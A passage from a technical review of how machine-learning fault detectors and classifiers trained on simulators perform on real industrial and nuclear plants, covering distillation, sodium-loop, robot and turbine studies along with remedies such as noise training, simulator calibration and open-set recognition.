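Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the drop. The first is that real faults, such as a pipe slowly clogging, develop gradually, over 10 to 60 minutes in continuous distillation. Early on, the readings stay within their normal variation, so a detector that waits for more data will be more reliable but slower to raise the alarm. The network that Lee and colleagues built for the APR1400 receives the current readings and their changes over five seconds, so it would have little information about a trend that takes half an hour.

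The second reason is that controllers hide faults. In the water and OME runs, a controller adjusts the heating to keep the liquid level in the reboiler steady. If a partial blockage lowers the level, the controller reduces the heating and the level returns almost to normal, so the clearest sign of the fault is the reduced heating. Hartung and colleagues therefore recommend giving detectors the control actions, such as valve positions and heater settings, as well as the measurements.

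The third reason is sensor noise, which is 0.5–2% of the reading in the pilot plant, compared with roughly 0.1% in the simulation.

All three explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately. Adding realistic noise to the simulated data, for example, would have shown how much of the drop noise alone could cause. The simulation also differs less from the real equipment than the paper suggests. The standard set of Tennessee Eastman faults includes gradual ones, although the paper describes the faults as step changes. The supplement describes a normal Tennessee Eastman run as typical of operation with the controllers active, although the paper says control is often switched off.

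Anomalies in the training data may be a fourth reason. According to Hartung and colleagues, 20% of the water training samples and 24% of the butanol ones were anomalous, against 4% for OME, although Muraleedharan and colleagues describe the training runs as free of anomalies. If the percentages are right, the detectors learned some faults as part of normal operation. OME, which had the smallest share of anomalies, also had the highest scores. Three datasets are too few to settle this, but a plant could easily make the same mistake by training a detector on old records that nobody has checked for faults.

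Labelling errors are another possible cause of the drop. Hartung and colleagues rule them out because they know when each anomaly began and ended. That is convincing for the faults they caused deliberately, but Muraleedharan and colleagues identified the natural ones by inspecting the data, guided by expected operating limits and the operator's experience. Even an expert could mistake some of the spikes, drifts and oscillations in this plant's normal operation for faults. Some of these fluctuations occur because the feed pump has no automatic flow control.

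Arweiler and colleagues built a small glass batch distillation plant and ran 119 experiments on it. They report that methods with excellent results on Tennessee Eastman performed very poorly in preliminary tests on this plant, but they do not give the scores. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) have since released real chemical-process data, including data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. They could not publish every detail of that process, so outside researchers will find it harder to work out why a detector fails there.

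### Eleven detectors at a fixed false-positive rate

In the distillation results, the faults changed along with the equipment, so the real faults may have been harder to detect than the simulated ones. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, reduced this problem by constructing the disturbances the same way for both processes. The disturbances represent an attacker tampering with readings or commands, but several resemble ordinary faults, such as a drifting sensor or an unstable control loop.

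The real equipment was a test loop that circulates liquid sodium, with 143 recorded signals. The simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, had 53. For each process, Blakely trained the detectors on recordings of normal operation, inserted a disturbance into a copy of the recording and checked whether the detectors flagged the altered samples. The software defines each disturbance by the role of the signals it changes, for example "a flow to oscillate", which lets seven of the nine disturbances run on both processes. The other two need equipment that the simulated plant lacks.

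The size of a disturbance depends on the range of the signal it alters. If a signal has a lower limit $\ell$ and a range of width $S$, the software draws a new level

$$x = \ell + S\,b, \qquad b \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$$

where the beta distribution produces a number between 0 and 1. Its two parameters depend on the severity, which has four tiers. At tier 1 the draws spread about as widely as the signal's normal readings, and at tier 2 their standard deviation is one-sixth of the range. Blakely gives the parameters for one simulated signal. For a temperature with a range of 100–200 °C, they would mean a standard deviation of about 5 °C at tier 1 and 17 °C at tier 2. Tier 3 concentrates the draws near the limits, and tier 4 extends the range beyond them.

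Blakely reports the main results at tier 2, where disturbances are well outside normal variation but stay within the limits that would trigger an ordinary alarm. Each detector had a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, or at most about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds. The distillation study used F1 and AUPRC without fixing a false-positive rate.

The 11 detectors fall into four families. The classical family includes principal component analysis (PCA), which learns how normal readings vary together and flags readings that do not fit the pattern. The neural family consists of an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs the readings, and a network that forecasts the next ones. The dependency family learns which signals are related, and the causal family is designed to learn which signals drive others.

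The table gives the best recall any member of each family achieved, first on the simulator and then on the sodium loop. It omits the seventh disturbance, a replay of old readings, because every family scored zero on it in both processes. The averages in the last row include those zeros and do not appear in the paper.

| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
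| Oscillating flow | 1.00 → 0.06 | 0.34 → 0.01 | 0.84 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
| Small setpoint changes | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.65 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.01 | 0.95 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Related signals shifted together | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 0.83 → 0.09 |
| Loss of sensor precision | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.07 |
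| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.17 |
| Average, including replay | 0.86 → 0.72 | 0.49 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.15 | 0.83 → 0.29 |

The classical family got worse on only one disturbance, the oscillating flow. The neural family fell from an average of 0.49 to almost nothing.

Recall here is the share of altered samples that a detector flags, so it does not directly measure how many events would be missed. An operator might need only one flag to notice a long disturbance. The table also lists only the best detector for each disturbance, so a plant might have to run several detectors at once, and accept the false alarms from all of them, to match the classical column.

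A single detection method may not be enough. Change-point detection, a classical method that measures how quickly each signal changes, perfectly separated normal from altered samples on four of the disturbances. But it did no better than guessing on the sodium loop when Blakely shifted a group of signals by a constant amount, because such a shift leaves the differences between successive readings unchanged.

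Blakely does not identify the cause of the drop, but the design makes two of the explanations from the distillation study unlikely. Blakely added the disturbances to existing recordings, so controllers could not have responded and masked them. The disturbances also followed the same timing rules on both processes, so a difference between sudden and gradual faults is an unlikely cause. Noisier or more variable normal data could still explain the drop, as could the larger number of signals.

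### Limits of the sodium-loop study

The neural-network results deserve the most caution. Blakely gave each detector one configuration for both processes and never tuned the neural networks' settings. The networks' results also varied with the random starting point of training. Four other detectors, including all three causal ones, received only 20 to 30 signals because the full set would have taken too much computation, so they could not detect changes in the signals left out.

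The test periods fell within the training periods, so the detectors had been trained on the normal version of each recording that Blakely altered. Blakely also set their thresholds on data used in training. In a plant, a detector would have to work on data recorded after its training. Nobody knows how much this overlap affected each family.

One setting also affected the two processes differently. Several detectors, including both neural ones, average the 30 most unusual signals to produce a single score. That is more than half of the signals in the simulation but only about a fifth of those in the sodium loop.

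The sodium-loop paper is a preprint submitted to the IEEE, while the distillation study is a peer-reviewed conference paper. That is a reason for some extra caution about the sodium-loop results, although Blakely describes their limitations in unusual detail.

### Whether the ranking carries over

A benchmark could still be useful for choosing a detector if the best ones on the simulator were also the best ones on the plant. Blakely ranked the detectors on both processes and calculated Kendall's $\tau_b$, which is based on pairs. A pair of detectors is concordant if the same one does better on both processes, and discordant if they swap places. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

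$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_1)(C+D+T_2)}}$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied on only one of the processes. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and opposite rankings give −1.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, $\tau_b$ was 0.54, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.67. This ranking covers ten detectors because one other produced too few distinct scores to include. About ten of the 45 pairs of detectors swapped order. The correlation stayed positive at every false-positive rate that Blakely examined, but at 5% the interval included zero.

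The association was statistically significant in the main analysis ($p \approx 0.02$), but not when Blakely used only tier 2 ($p \approx 0.16$) or pooled the results differently ($p \approx 0.15$). Blakely therefore claims a positive association but not a significant one. So a benchmark can help narrow down a list of detectors, but it is weak evidence for choosing between the top two.

Rankings depended even more on the type of disturbance. Within the sodium loop, the median correlation between the rankings for two different disturbances was 0.42. Calculated the same way, the correlation between the two processes' rankings for the same disturbance was 0.60. This dependence may explain why rankings changed so much in the distillation study, where each dataset had its own faults. It also suggests that classifiers should be tested on faults similar to those expected at the plant.

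### Deep networks against classical methods

Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep networks consistently beat classical methods on real data, but Blakely found the opposite on the sodium loop. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Hartung and colleagues | Blakely |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 26 deep, 4 classical | 2 neural, 4 classical, 5 others |
| Tuning | Search over settings, up to 24 hours per method | One fixed configuration |
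| Faults | Physical faults in a running plant | Changes written into recordings |
| Measure | F1 and AUPRC | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
| Operating regime | Steady state | Nearly all steady state |

The way the distillation scores were compared explains part of the disagreement. The paper compares a "best deep" average F1 of 0.624 with a "best shallow" average of 0.562. The deep average uses the best network for each dataset, while the shallow average uses one method, WMD-AD, for all three. The best single network, LSTM-2S2-P, averaged 0.590, which is only 0.028 higher than WMD-AD.

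No network beat all four classical methods on all three datasets. Five networks beat all four on butanol, and seven others did on OME. Operators choosing one network in advance could easily have picked one that did worse than a classical method. Of the six types of method in the study, the classical methods had the highest average AUPRC.

The researchers described these results differently in February 2026, in the abstract they posted with the supplementary data. There they reported that simple techniques such as PCA often matched or outperformed complex models. That is closer to Blakely's finding and fits the scores better than the June paper's conclusion.

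The remaining disagreement is that Blakely's neural detectors did far worse than the classical ones, most likely because of tuning. Hartung and colleagues searched for good settings for every method, and neural networks usually need this more than PCA does. Blakely's comparison also includes only two networks, against 26 in the distillation study, so it cannot represent deep learning in general.

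The choice of measure probably contributed too. To catch faults at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector must score them above nearly every normal sample, so a few unusual normal samples can ruin its result. Blakely's autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.965 on one disturbance in the sodium loop, which means it usually ranked altered samples above normal ones. Yet at the 0.1% limit, neither neural detector flagged more than 10% of that disturbance's samples at tier 2. The distillation study used F1, which a detector could raise by allowing many more false alarms.

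The type of fault may matter as well. A real fault changes many signals over time as the controllers respond, and a network might learn to recognise that the pattern is abnormal. Blakely's disturbances change only the selected signals, which breaks their normal relationship to the rest, and PCA is well suited to detecting this. No experiment has tested this explanation by running both kinds of fault on the same plant.

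Differences in operating regime explain little, because both studies used mostly steady operation. Hartung and colleagues removed start-up and shutdown, and 96.4% of the segments in Blakely's recording were steady. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often change load or product, where a fixed statistical description of normal operation no longer fits. That expectation is reasonable but untested. The batch distillation data that Arweiler and colleagues released would suit a test, because a batch process is never in steady state.

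Blakely cites earlier work by Kravchik and Shabtai, who got high detection rates from PCA on three public sets of industrial attack data after carefully preparing the inputs. For now, a developer who proposes a neural detector should have to show that it beats a well-prepared PCA model on the plant's own data at the same false-positive rate. This test takes few resources, and on present evidence the network could well do worse than PCA.

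### What the drop means for a classifier

Neither study tested a model that names faults, so their results cannot be used to calculate how far a classifier's score would fall. For example, it would be wrong to reduce a simulator accuracy of 99% in proportion to the fall in average F1 from 0.859 to 0.532. A classifier learns from labelled examples and may recognise a faint but consistent sign that a detector misses, but it also has the harder job of telling similar faults apart. It could therefore do better or worse than the detectors did.

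Both studies also trained their detectors separately on each process. They show that a method with good benchmark scores can fail on a real plant even after training on that plant's own data. They do not show how well a model works when it is trained on a plant's simulator and then used in the plant itself, which is the usual plan for a nuclear classifier. Such a model would be exposed to the same noise and slow faults, as well as any differences between the simulator and the plant.

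The two studies also cannot separate the effect of simulation from the effect of changing to a different process. The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant with a reactor, and it was not designed to represent a distillation column or a sodium loop. Sodium loops might be harder to monitor than chemical plants even if both were real or both were simulated.

Some of the reasons for the drop would still apply to classifiers. In Shin and Lee's study, a classifier tested on noisier simulator data than it was trained on got one answer in seven wrong. Before any plant trial, a developer can check for similar weaknesses by adding as much noise as the plant's instruments produce, running slow faults with the controllers active, and including control actions among the inputs.

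Separating the effects of simulation from those of the process would require a simulator and a real plant of the same design, with the same faults in both. Muraleedharan and colleagues plan to build a physical model of their distillation plant, which would make this possible. Researchers could then train a classifier on the simulated faults and test it on the real ones, although the small number of real runs would still limit the precision of any accuracy estimate.

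## Checking the simulator against the plant and adapting the classifier

A nuclear plant's classifier is usually trained on a simulator of a similar plant, so its accuracy in the field depends on how closely the simulated signals match the real plant's. American plants already test their operator-training simulators against a national standard. In 2021 Lee and colleagues relied on that standard to argue that a classifier trained on their simulator could be used in practice.

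One of them, Seung Jun Lee, has published evidence against this argument, some of it two years earlier. Shin and Lee (2019) found in *Abnormal State Diagnosis about Actual Sensor Data with Noise* that a few percent of sensor noise ruined a classifier trained on clean simulator data. Cho and Lee warn in *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends* that differences between simulator and plant variables may degrade a diagnosis model in a real plant. The warning has better support than the 2021 argument, and the tests in the standard help explain why.

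### What the training standard checks

The current edition of the ANSI/ANS-3.5 standard, *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (ANSI, 2018), sets requirements for the full-scope simulators that American operators use for training and examinations. The American Nuclear Society (2019) lists five kinds of performance test in the standard: steady-state, transient, scenario-based, reactor core and post-event.

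In 2003 and 2004 staff of the NRC answered questions from simulator owners about the 1998 edition, and the answers show how strict the tests are. In steady state, certain readings have to match the plant within 2%. The criteria for a malfunction are looser:

- Each observable reading changes in the expected direction.
- The simulator produces every alarm and automatic action that the plant would produce.
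- It produces none that the plant would not.

The expected response is often an engineer's best estimate, which the standard accepts where plant data do not exist. In such cases, the NRC staff thought that experts should at least be able to review a finished run and confirm that the key readings had moved in the right direction. For example, a report on the Fort Calhoun Station simulator, tested under the 1985 edition of the standard, lists plant procedures and best estimate as the basis for assessing one group of coolant-system tests. One of those tests consisted of checking that the right indicators and alarms came on.

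These tests are enough for training operators, but a network can use any regularity in its thousand inputs, including ones that no operator would notice. It may depend on a reading for which the standard sets no tolerance. Even a tolerance of 2% of the reading allows an error of 6 °C in a coolant temperature of 300 °C, and a mild fault may change the temperature by less than that. The malfunction criteria do not cover noise, and they set no limits on the size or speed of a change, although two faults that lower the same pressure may differ only in these respects.

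Inspectors also generally leave a discrepancy out of their reports if it doesn't affect what operators do, even though it could have a large effect on a network. The working group behind the standard limited its scope to training and examination, though it encourages people to borrow the tests for other uses. The NRC's *Simulation facilities* rule is similarly narrow, covering operating tests and the experience applicants need for a licence.

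### A simulated and a real feedwater pump trip

At Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, Kim and colleagues had access to the plant's records. In 2019 they plotted simulator and plant readings for normal operation and found that most had similar values. They also compared a simulated feedwater pump trip with a real one. The main readings followed similar curves but differed in level and detail. They concluded that the simulated dynamics were good enough to train a network.

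That may be true, but the comparison is too coarse to establish it. The engineers judged the curves by eye and did not publish the error for each signal or any accuracy on plant data. They plotted the comparison for normal operation on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10,000, on which a 10% difference moves a point by less than 1% of the chart's height.

Their list of the differences is more useful. One difference is a constant offset. The pressuriser, the tank that controls reactor coolant pressure, has a permitted band of water levels, and the plant may run steadily at a level the simulator never uses. Their remedy is to give the network changes in the level reading instead of the reading itself.

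Scaling can magnify an offset. Suppose a simulated reading stays between 48 and 52, and the developer scales this range to 0–1. A normal plant reading of 55 then becomes 1.75, far outside the training data. Kim and colleagues recommend choosing ranges that cover both normal and abnormal operation.

Some signals, such as radiation readings, fluctuate a lot during ordinary operation. A scaling range wide enough to suppress this fluctuation also hides the response to a fault, unless that response is much larger than the fluctuation.

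They illustrated the offset remedy with a leaking safety relief valve. They displayed about 2,000 readings from one moment as a grey image, and the image of the leak looked almost the same as that of normal operation. Subtracting a reference image of normal operation from both made the two easy to tell apart.

### How an offset turns a pump trip into a leak

A small invented example shows what an offset can do. A classifier receives the pump pressure and the tank level of a cooling water loop, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. It has learned one typical pattern for each condition from the simulator, and it picks the pattern $k$ with the smallest distance

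$$d_k = \sqrt{(p - p_k)^2 + (l - l_k)^2}$$

where $p$ is pressure and $l$ is level. The plant keeps its tank at 55%, while the simulator keeps it at 60%.

| | Pressure | Level | Change in pressure | Change in level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulator, normal | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator, pump trip | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Simulator, leak | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Plant, normal | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
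| Plant, pump trip | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0 |

When the real pump trips, the plant's readings are 0.05 away from the simulator's readings for a pump trip but only 0.01 away from its readings for a leak, so the classifier reports a leak. If the classifier instead uses the plant's changes from its own normal state and the simulator's changes from its own, the distance is 0 for the pump trip and 0.06 for the leak, and the classifier reports a pump trip.

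The offset causes no false alarms in normal operation, because the plant's normal readings are still much closer to the simulator's normal pattern (0.05) than to either fault pattern (about 0.20). Months of normal plant data would therefore not reveal the problem.

Subtraction does not correct a difference in the size of the response. If a real leak lowered the level by only 0.025 in the same time, the changes would be closer to the pump trip pattern, and the classifier would report a pump trip. Subtracting one noisy reading from another also increases random noise by a factor of about 1.4 ($\sqrt{2}$), although averaging the reference over a longer period avoids most of this increase.

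### Filtering noise and training with it

Shin and Lee tested how much noise a classifier could tolerate. They based their noise levels on a comparison of real and simulated flow readings, which suggested about 1–5% noise for real sensors. The classifier was a recurrent network, which reads samples in order. It had to distinguish three simulated faults, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The test data came from the simulator, with random noise added, not from a plant.

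They tried two remedies, smoothing the test data with a filter and adding noise to the training data. The best of their four filters was a plain moving average over nine seconds.

| Noise in test data | No remedy | Moving average | Trained with 2% noise | Trained with 3% noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 99.7% | – | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 91.5% | – | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| 2% | 67.7% | – | 99.7% | 95.8% |
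| 3% | 53.1% | 68.6% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 4% | 45.6% | 57.9% | 92.9% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 45.1% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 90.2% |

Smoothing helped less than it should have. Averaging nine independent readings cuts random noise to a third, so it should have reduced 3% noise to 1%. The network scored 91.5% with 1% noise, but only 68.6% when 3% noise was smoothed. Shin and Lee do not explain the shortfall. One possible reason is that neighbouring averages share eight of their nine readings, so the remaining noise drifts slowly up and down, and a recurrent network may respond to this drift as if it were a trend. Training the network on smoothed data might have helped, but Shin and Lee smoothed only the test data.

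Training with noise worked much better, although the network trained with 3% noise did slightly worse at 1% and 2% noise than the one trained with 2%. The right amount depends on the plant. The plant owner has an advantage over researchers because ordinary operating records show how much each signal fluctuates, so the owner doesn't have to guess one percentage for all of them.

The added noise should also resemble the noise in plant data. Shin and Lee used Gaussian noise, but real fluctuations can include spikes, slow oscillations and disturbances that affect several sensors at once. Adding fluctuations from plant records to simulated faults would preserve these patterns. Neither remedy is meant for failed sensors, which need separate tests.

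### Trends in place of values

Cho and Lee (2023), in *The Compatible Abnormality Diagnosis Model in the distinct Nuclear Power Plants*, first compared two simulators of similar 1,400-megawatt reactors, one of them for the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates. The simulators differed in the starting level of one tank and how much that level rose. They also differed in how much the temperature of the cooling water leaving the condenser changed and how long it took to recover. If simulators of such similar reactors differ, a generic simulator is a poor substitute for a model of the particular plant.

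Researchers who could not get real plant data tested their classifier on altered simulator data. The classifier used 88 readings to choose between normal operation and ten faults. In the training runs, each fault grew to full size over 10 seconds. In the test runs, faults grew over 0, 20 or 30 seconds. The researchers then added random offsets and noise and changed the size of the responses.

In their remedy, the software first calculates how much each reading changes from just before the fault to a minute later. It then converts the change into degrees of membership in fuzzy categories such as "decrease", "steady" and "increase". A small rise might count as 0.8 steady and 0.2 increase. With suitable categories, any large rise counts fully as an increase, so the network is less sensitive to its exact size.

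| Inputs to a simple neural network | Accuracy, milder alterations | Accuracy, stronger alterations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Readings | 9.39% | 9.09% |
| Changes | 94.67% | 85.52% |
| Changes in three fuzzy categories | 97.39% | 92.39% |
| Changes in seven fuzzy categories | 99.03% | 94.61% |

The network that received plain readings did no better than one that always gave the same answer, which would score one in eleven, or 9.09%. Subtraction accounted for most of the improvement, and the fuzzy categories added more when the alterations were stronger. A convolutional network with the same fuzzy inputs did worse than the simple one in every case, which Cho and Lee attribute to overfitting. The gap was less than half a percentage point with the milder alterations, but with the stronger ones and three categories the convolutional network scored 83.21%, about nine points below the simple one.

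The plain network's complete failure is surprising, and the size of the alterations is unclear. Cho and Lee describe the milder offsets as N(0, 0.05), so a typical offset is 5% of the scale if 0.05 is the standard deviation, or 22% if it is the variance. The networks that used changes probably also had a wider scaling range, so subtraction may not explain all of their advantage.

A bigger problem for plant use is that the software relied on a known start time for each fault. Every fault started at 61 seconds, and the software subtracted the readings at 60 seconds from those at 120. In a plant, nobody knows in advance when a fault will start. The software could instead subtract the readings taken a minute earlier from the current ones, but a pipe that clogs over half an hour, like some of the faults in the distillation study by Hartung and colleagues, would produce only a small difference.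 It could subtract readings from the last period that operators confirmed as normal, but an ordinary change of power would then look like a large deviation. The developer has to choose which earlier readings to subtract and test that choice on both slow faults and power changes.

### Calibrating the simulator

The remedies so far change the network's input. Engineers can also adjust the simulator until it reproduces plant records. Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* for the small glass distillation plant on which Arweiler and colleagues had run 119 experiments.

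They calibrated the simulator on a single normal run. The main adjustment was to the heat that the column's glass and steel absorb. They changed a correction factor by hand, compared the simulated and measured curves after each change, and settled on 2.5 times the original estimate for the column. They then simulated 114 other experiments with the same setting.

In the few cases discussed in detail, how well the simulator matched the real plant depended on the disturbance. When the heating changed, the simulated flows had the right shape and size. Changing the share of condensed liquid that returns to the column moved the simulated flows in the right direction but not far enough. Raising the pressure produced the largest temperature errors, mainly because the model has no pressure controller. In one run, the simulator also predicted a brief change in composition that the real measurements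 were too infrequent to show, so a classifier trained to look for that change would not find it in the plant data.

Werner and colleagues could simulate only 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies. They left out foaming, sensor noise and drift, among others, because the model cannot represent them. They compared the simulator with real measurements but did not train a detector or a classifier, so the effect of the calibration on accuracy is unknown.

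*FactoryNet* (Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2026) tested simulator-trained models on real robot arms that pick up and place objects. The models learned from labelled faults but output only whether a fault was present, so the results are for fault detection. The study measured performance by AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

Without calibration, the simulator was useless for training fault detectors. A detector trained on a simulated UR3 arm scored 0.49 on the real UR3, and one trained on a simulated KUKA arm scored 0.50 on the real KUKA. Detectors trained on real recordings from the same session scored 0.85–0.90, so the faults were detectable.

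Petersen and colleagues also tried to align the simulated data with the real data statistically, without changing the simulator. One method worked so well that a model that had perfectly distinguished simulated from real data could barely do so afterward, but fault detection improved only from 0.501 to 0.519. The simulated data as a whole looked more realistic, but the simulated faults still did not resemble the real ones.

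The same simulator represented normal work much better than faults. Models trained on its data to recognise the stage of a task reached 76% of the accuracy of models trained on real data for the UR3 arm, and 67% for the KUKA arm. Close agreement in normal operation is therefore weak evidence that a simulator represents faults accurately, and the same could easily be true for a power plant.

They then calibrated the simulator to one fault on the UR3, a box that weighed 1.2 kg instead of 0.6 kg. They corrected the weights, the controller's load compensation and the command delays. A detector trained only on the calibrated simulation scored 0.91–0.98 on real motor current, compared with 0.61 before calibration. On the difference between commanded and actual joint positions, it reached 0.76–0.79, but only after they had also modelled the irregular timing of the real data logger. A plant's data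 system can also introduce timing errors, so it belongs in the comparison between simulator and plant.

The result is encouraging, but it is hard to transfer to a power plant. The calibration used real recordings of the fault that the detector had to find. A plant with such recordings could train on them directly, which scored even higher here, at 0.99–1.00. The calibrated simulator did not help with a different payload fault on the KUKA, where it scored 0.42 on motor current, partly because the current shifted in the opposite direction. Petersen and colleagues call the UR3 result a case study. They also could not fully rule out an effect of the recording conditions, because the length of the gripper's pause alone was enough to separate the faulty runs from the normal ones.

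### Transfer learning with a little plant data

Transfer learning starts with a trained network and retrains part of it on a small amount of data from the new setting. Han and Kwon's *Transfer Learning-based Adaptive Diagnosis for Power Plants under Varying Operating Conditions* tests this on real data from a gas turbine in a Korean power plant. The turbine had eight emergency shutdowns, called trips, in four years. For each trip, the dataset has 128 normal and 128 abnormal samples, each covering 60 minutes of readings from 118 sensors. The network classifies samples as normal or abnormal but does not identify the fault.

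A network trained on one trip usually failed on the others. In most of these failures, it gave the same answer for every sample. Han and Kwon then kept some of its early layers fixed and retrained the rest on 60 samples from the new trip. The retrained network performed nearly as well as one trained on all the data from both trips.

The experiment is weaker evidence about future events than it appears, because the 60 samples came from the same trip as the test samples. The samples probably also overlap, since Han and Kwon collected each set on the dates of the anomaly and 256 separate one-hour samples would take more than ten days to record. The network may have learned to recognise the rest of an event it was partly trained on, which is another form of the leakage problem. A more realistic test would retrain the network on one trip and test it on a later one.

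They also varied the share of abnormal samples among the 60. The method still worked when only one in ten was abnormal, but it performed much worse when none were. A nuclear plant would usually face the latter case, because it has plenty of normal data but no examples of most faults. Han and Kwon say that retraining without abnormal examples is still an unsolved problem.

Their study transfers a network between real events on one turbine, not from a simulator to a plant. The nearest evidence on mixing simulated and real data comes from the robots, where adding uncalibrated simulated data to 200 real recordings lowered AUROC from 0.686 to 0.583. A developer who adapts a network with plant data should therefore compare it with one trained on the plant data alone, if there are enough data to train one.

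### Comparing simulator and plant signal by signal

The developer should learn how the simulator and the plant differ before choosing any of these remedies. The following procedure finds the differences and needs only plant records, the simulator and the trained classifier.

1. **Match the signals.** For each classifier input, find the plant instrument that supplies it and check the units, location, sampling rate and any filtering. Remove inputs that no instrument measures.

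2. **Compare steady operation.** Choose stable periods at each power level of intended use, and run the simulator at the same settings. For each signal, record the difference in the average, the size of the fluctuations and the share of plant values outside the scaling range. Check also whether signals that move together in the plant do so in the simulator.

3. **Judge each offset by the change that matters.** An offset of 2% is harmless in a signal that jumps by 50% during a fault and serious in one that moves by 3%. A suitable measure is
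$$r = \frac{|\bar{x}_{\text{plant}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sim}}|}{|\Delta|}$$
where the bars denote averages and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in that signal that the classifier needs in order to separate two conditions. In the cooling water example, $r$ is 0.05/0.06, or 0.83. If one signal decides between two conditions, as it does there, any value above 0.5 can change the answer.

4. **Replay recorded events.** Useful events include pump trips, power changes, switches between pumps and routine equipment tests. Start the simulator from the same conditions and repeat the operators' actions at the same times. For each signal, compare the direction, delay, size and speed of the change and the time to recover.

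5. **Score the curves, but check the onset separately.** Idaho National Laboratory's *A Statistical Method for Benchmarking Nuclear Reactor Plant Models* (2024) includes a measure called percent validated, which can serve as the share of points where the simulator agrees with the measurement to within its uncertainty:
$$\text{PV} = \frac{\text{number of points with } |P_i - O_i| \le E_U}{N}$$
Here $P_i$ is the computed value, $O_i$ the measured one, $E_U$ the measurement uncertainty and $N$ the number of points. In the laboratory's example, a computer model of a large pipe break in a test reactor scores 0.874. A high score can hide an error at the start of an event. In a 20-minute recording, a simulator could be wrong for the whole of the first 30 seconds and still score 0.975, although an early diagnosis depends on those seconds.

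6. **Run both versions through the classifier.** If it names the event correctly in the simulated version but not in the plant recording, replace the plant signals with simulated ones, one group at a time, until the answer changes. This shows which signals caused the error. Take the normal data for comparison from just before the event, because recordings from different days can differ for unrelated reasons. On the KUKA robot, the day of recording alone predicted whether a run was faulty with an AUROC of 0.94.

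7. **Decide what to do with each signal.** Use changes if the problem is an offset, and add realistic noise if the plant signal fluctuates more. If the response has the wrong size or speed, calibrate the simulator, using some of the recorded events and keeping the others for a final check. Drop a signal that none of this fixes. Each of these steps produces a new classifier, which has to go through the simulator tests again.

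8. **Repeat after changes.** ANSI/ANS-3.5 lets owners update a simulator before or after they modify the plant, so the two can differ for a time. New models in the simulator also call for a new comparison.

The plant will have no recordings of most faults on the classifier's list. Replaying a recorded feedwater pump trip gives some assurance about other faults that move the same feedwater signals, but almost none about a leak in another system.

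## Testing unknown events, failed sensors and small input changes

The recordings that a plant can replay cover only a few of the faults on a classifier's list, and the list is never complete. In service, a classifier will eventually receive data from an event that nobody simulated, a reading from a broken instrument, or readings slightly different from any in its training data. High accuracy on listed faults with working sensors is almost no evidence of how it will perform in these cases, so each needs its own test.

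### Why a new event gets a familiar name

An invented classifier for a cooling water loop shows the problem. Let $a$ be the drop in pump pressure and $b$ the drop in tank level, scaled so that a typical leak gives 1 for both. Suppose that training has produced these raw scores:

$$x_{\text{normal}} = 3, \qquad x_{\text{trip}} = 6a - 6b, \qquad x_{\text{leak}} = 6b$$

| Event | $a$ | $b$ | Scores (normal, trip, leak) | Condition reported | Softmax value |
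|---|---:|---:|---|---|---:|
| Normal operation | 0 | 0 | 3, 0, 0 | Normal | 0.91 |
| Pump trip | 1 | 0 | 3, 6, 0 | Pump trip | 0.95 |
| Leak | 1 | 1 | 3, 0, 6 | Leak | 0.95 |
| Water entering the loop | 0 | −1 | 3, 6, −6 | Pump trip | 0.95 |
| The same, twice as fast | 0 | −2 | 3, 12, −12 | Pump trip | 0.9999 |

In the last two rows, a heat-exchanger tube has failed and water from a system at higher pressure is entering the loop. The tank level rises while the pump runs normally. This event is not on the list, but the classifier reports a pump trip, with a softmax value as high as for a real trip. When the inflow doubles, the value rises to 0.9999, so raising the display threshold would not help.

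The error comes from how the classifier separates its listed faults. A falling level is evidence for a leak and against a pump trip, so a rising level counts as evidence for a trip, and no training example limits this effect. The softmax values must also add up to 1, and there is no output for "none of these". *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models* (Kim, Chae and Koo, 2024) describes the same weakness in nuclear accident classifiers and adds that neural networks tend to give one condition a value near 100% even when the event was absent from training.

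### Leaving a fault out of training

To test how the classifier handles unknown faults, the developer removes every scenario of one fault from the training data, trains the classifier and then presents the missing fault, for which the correct answer is "don't know". The developer repeats this for each fault on the list and reports two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown-fault samples that the classifier assigns to a listed condition, and the false rejection rate is the share of samples from listed conditions for which it answers "don't know".

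Kim, Chae and Koo ran this test on three types of accident from a compact simulator of a 900-megawatt reactor. Their classifiers abstained by a method called OpenMax, which needs no retraining:

1. For each listed condition, average the raw scores of the training samples that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far those samples lie from their average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances.
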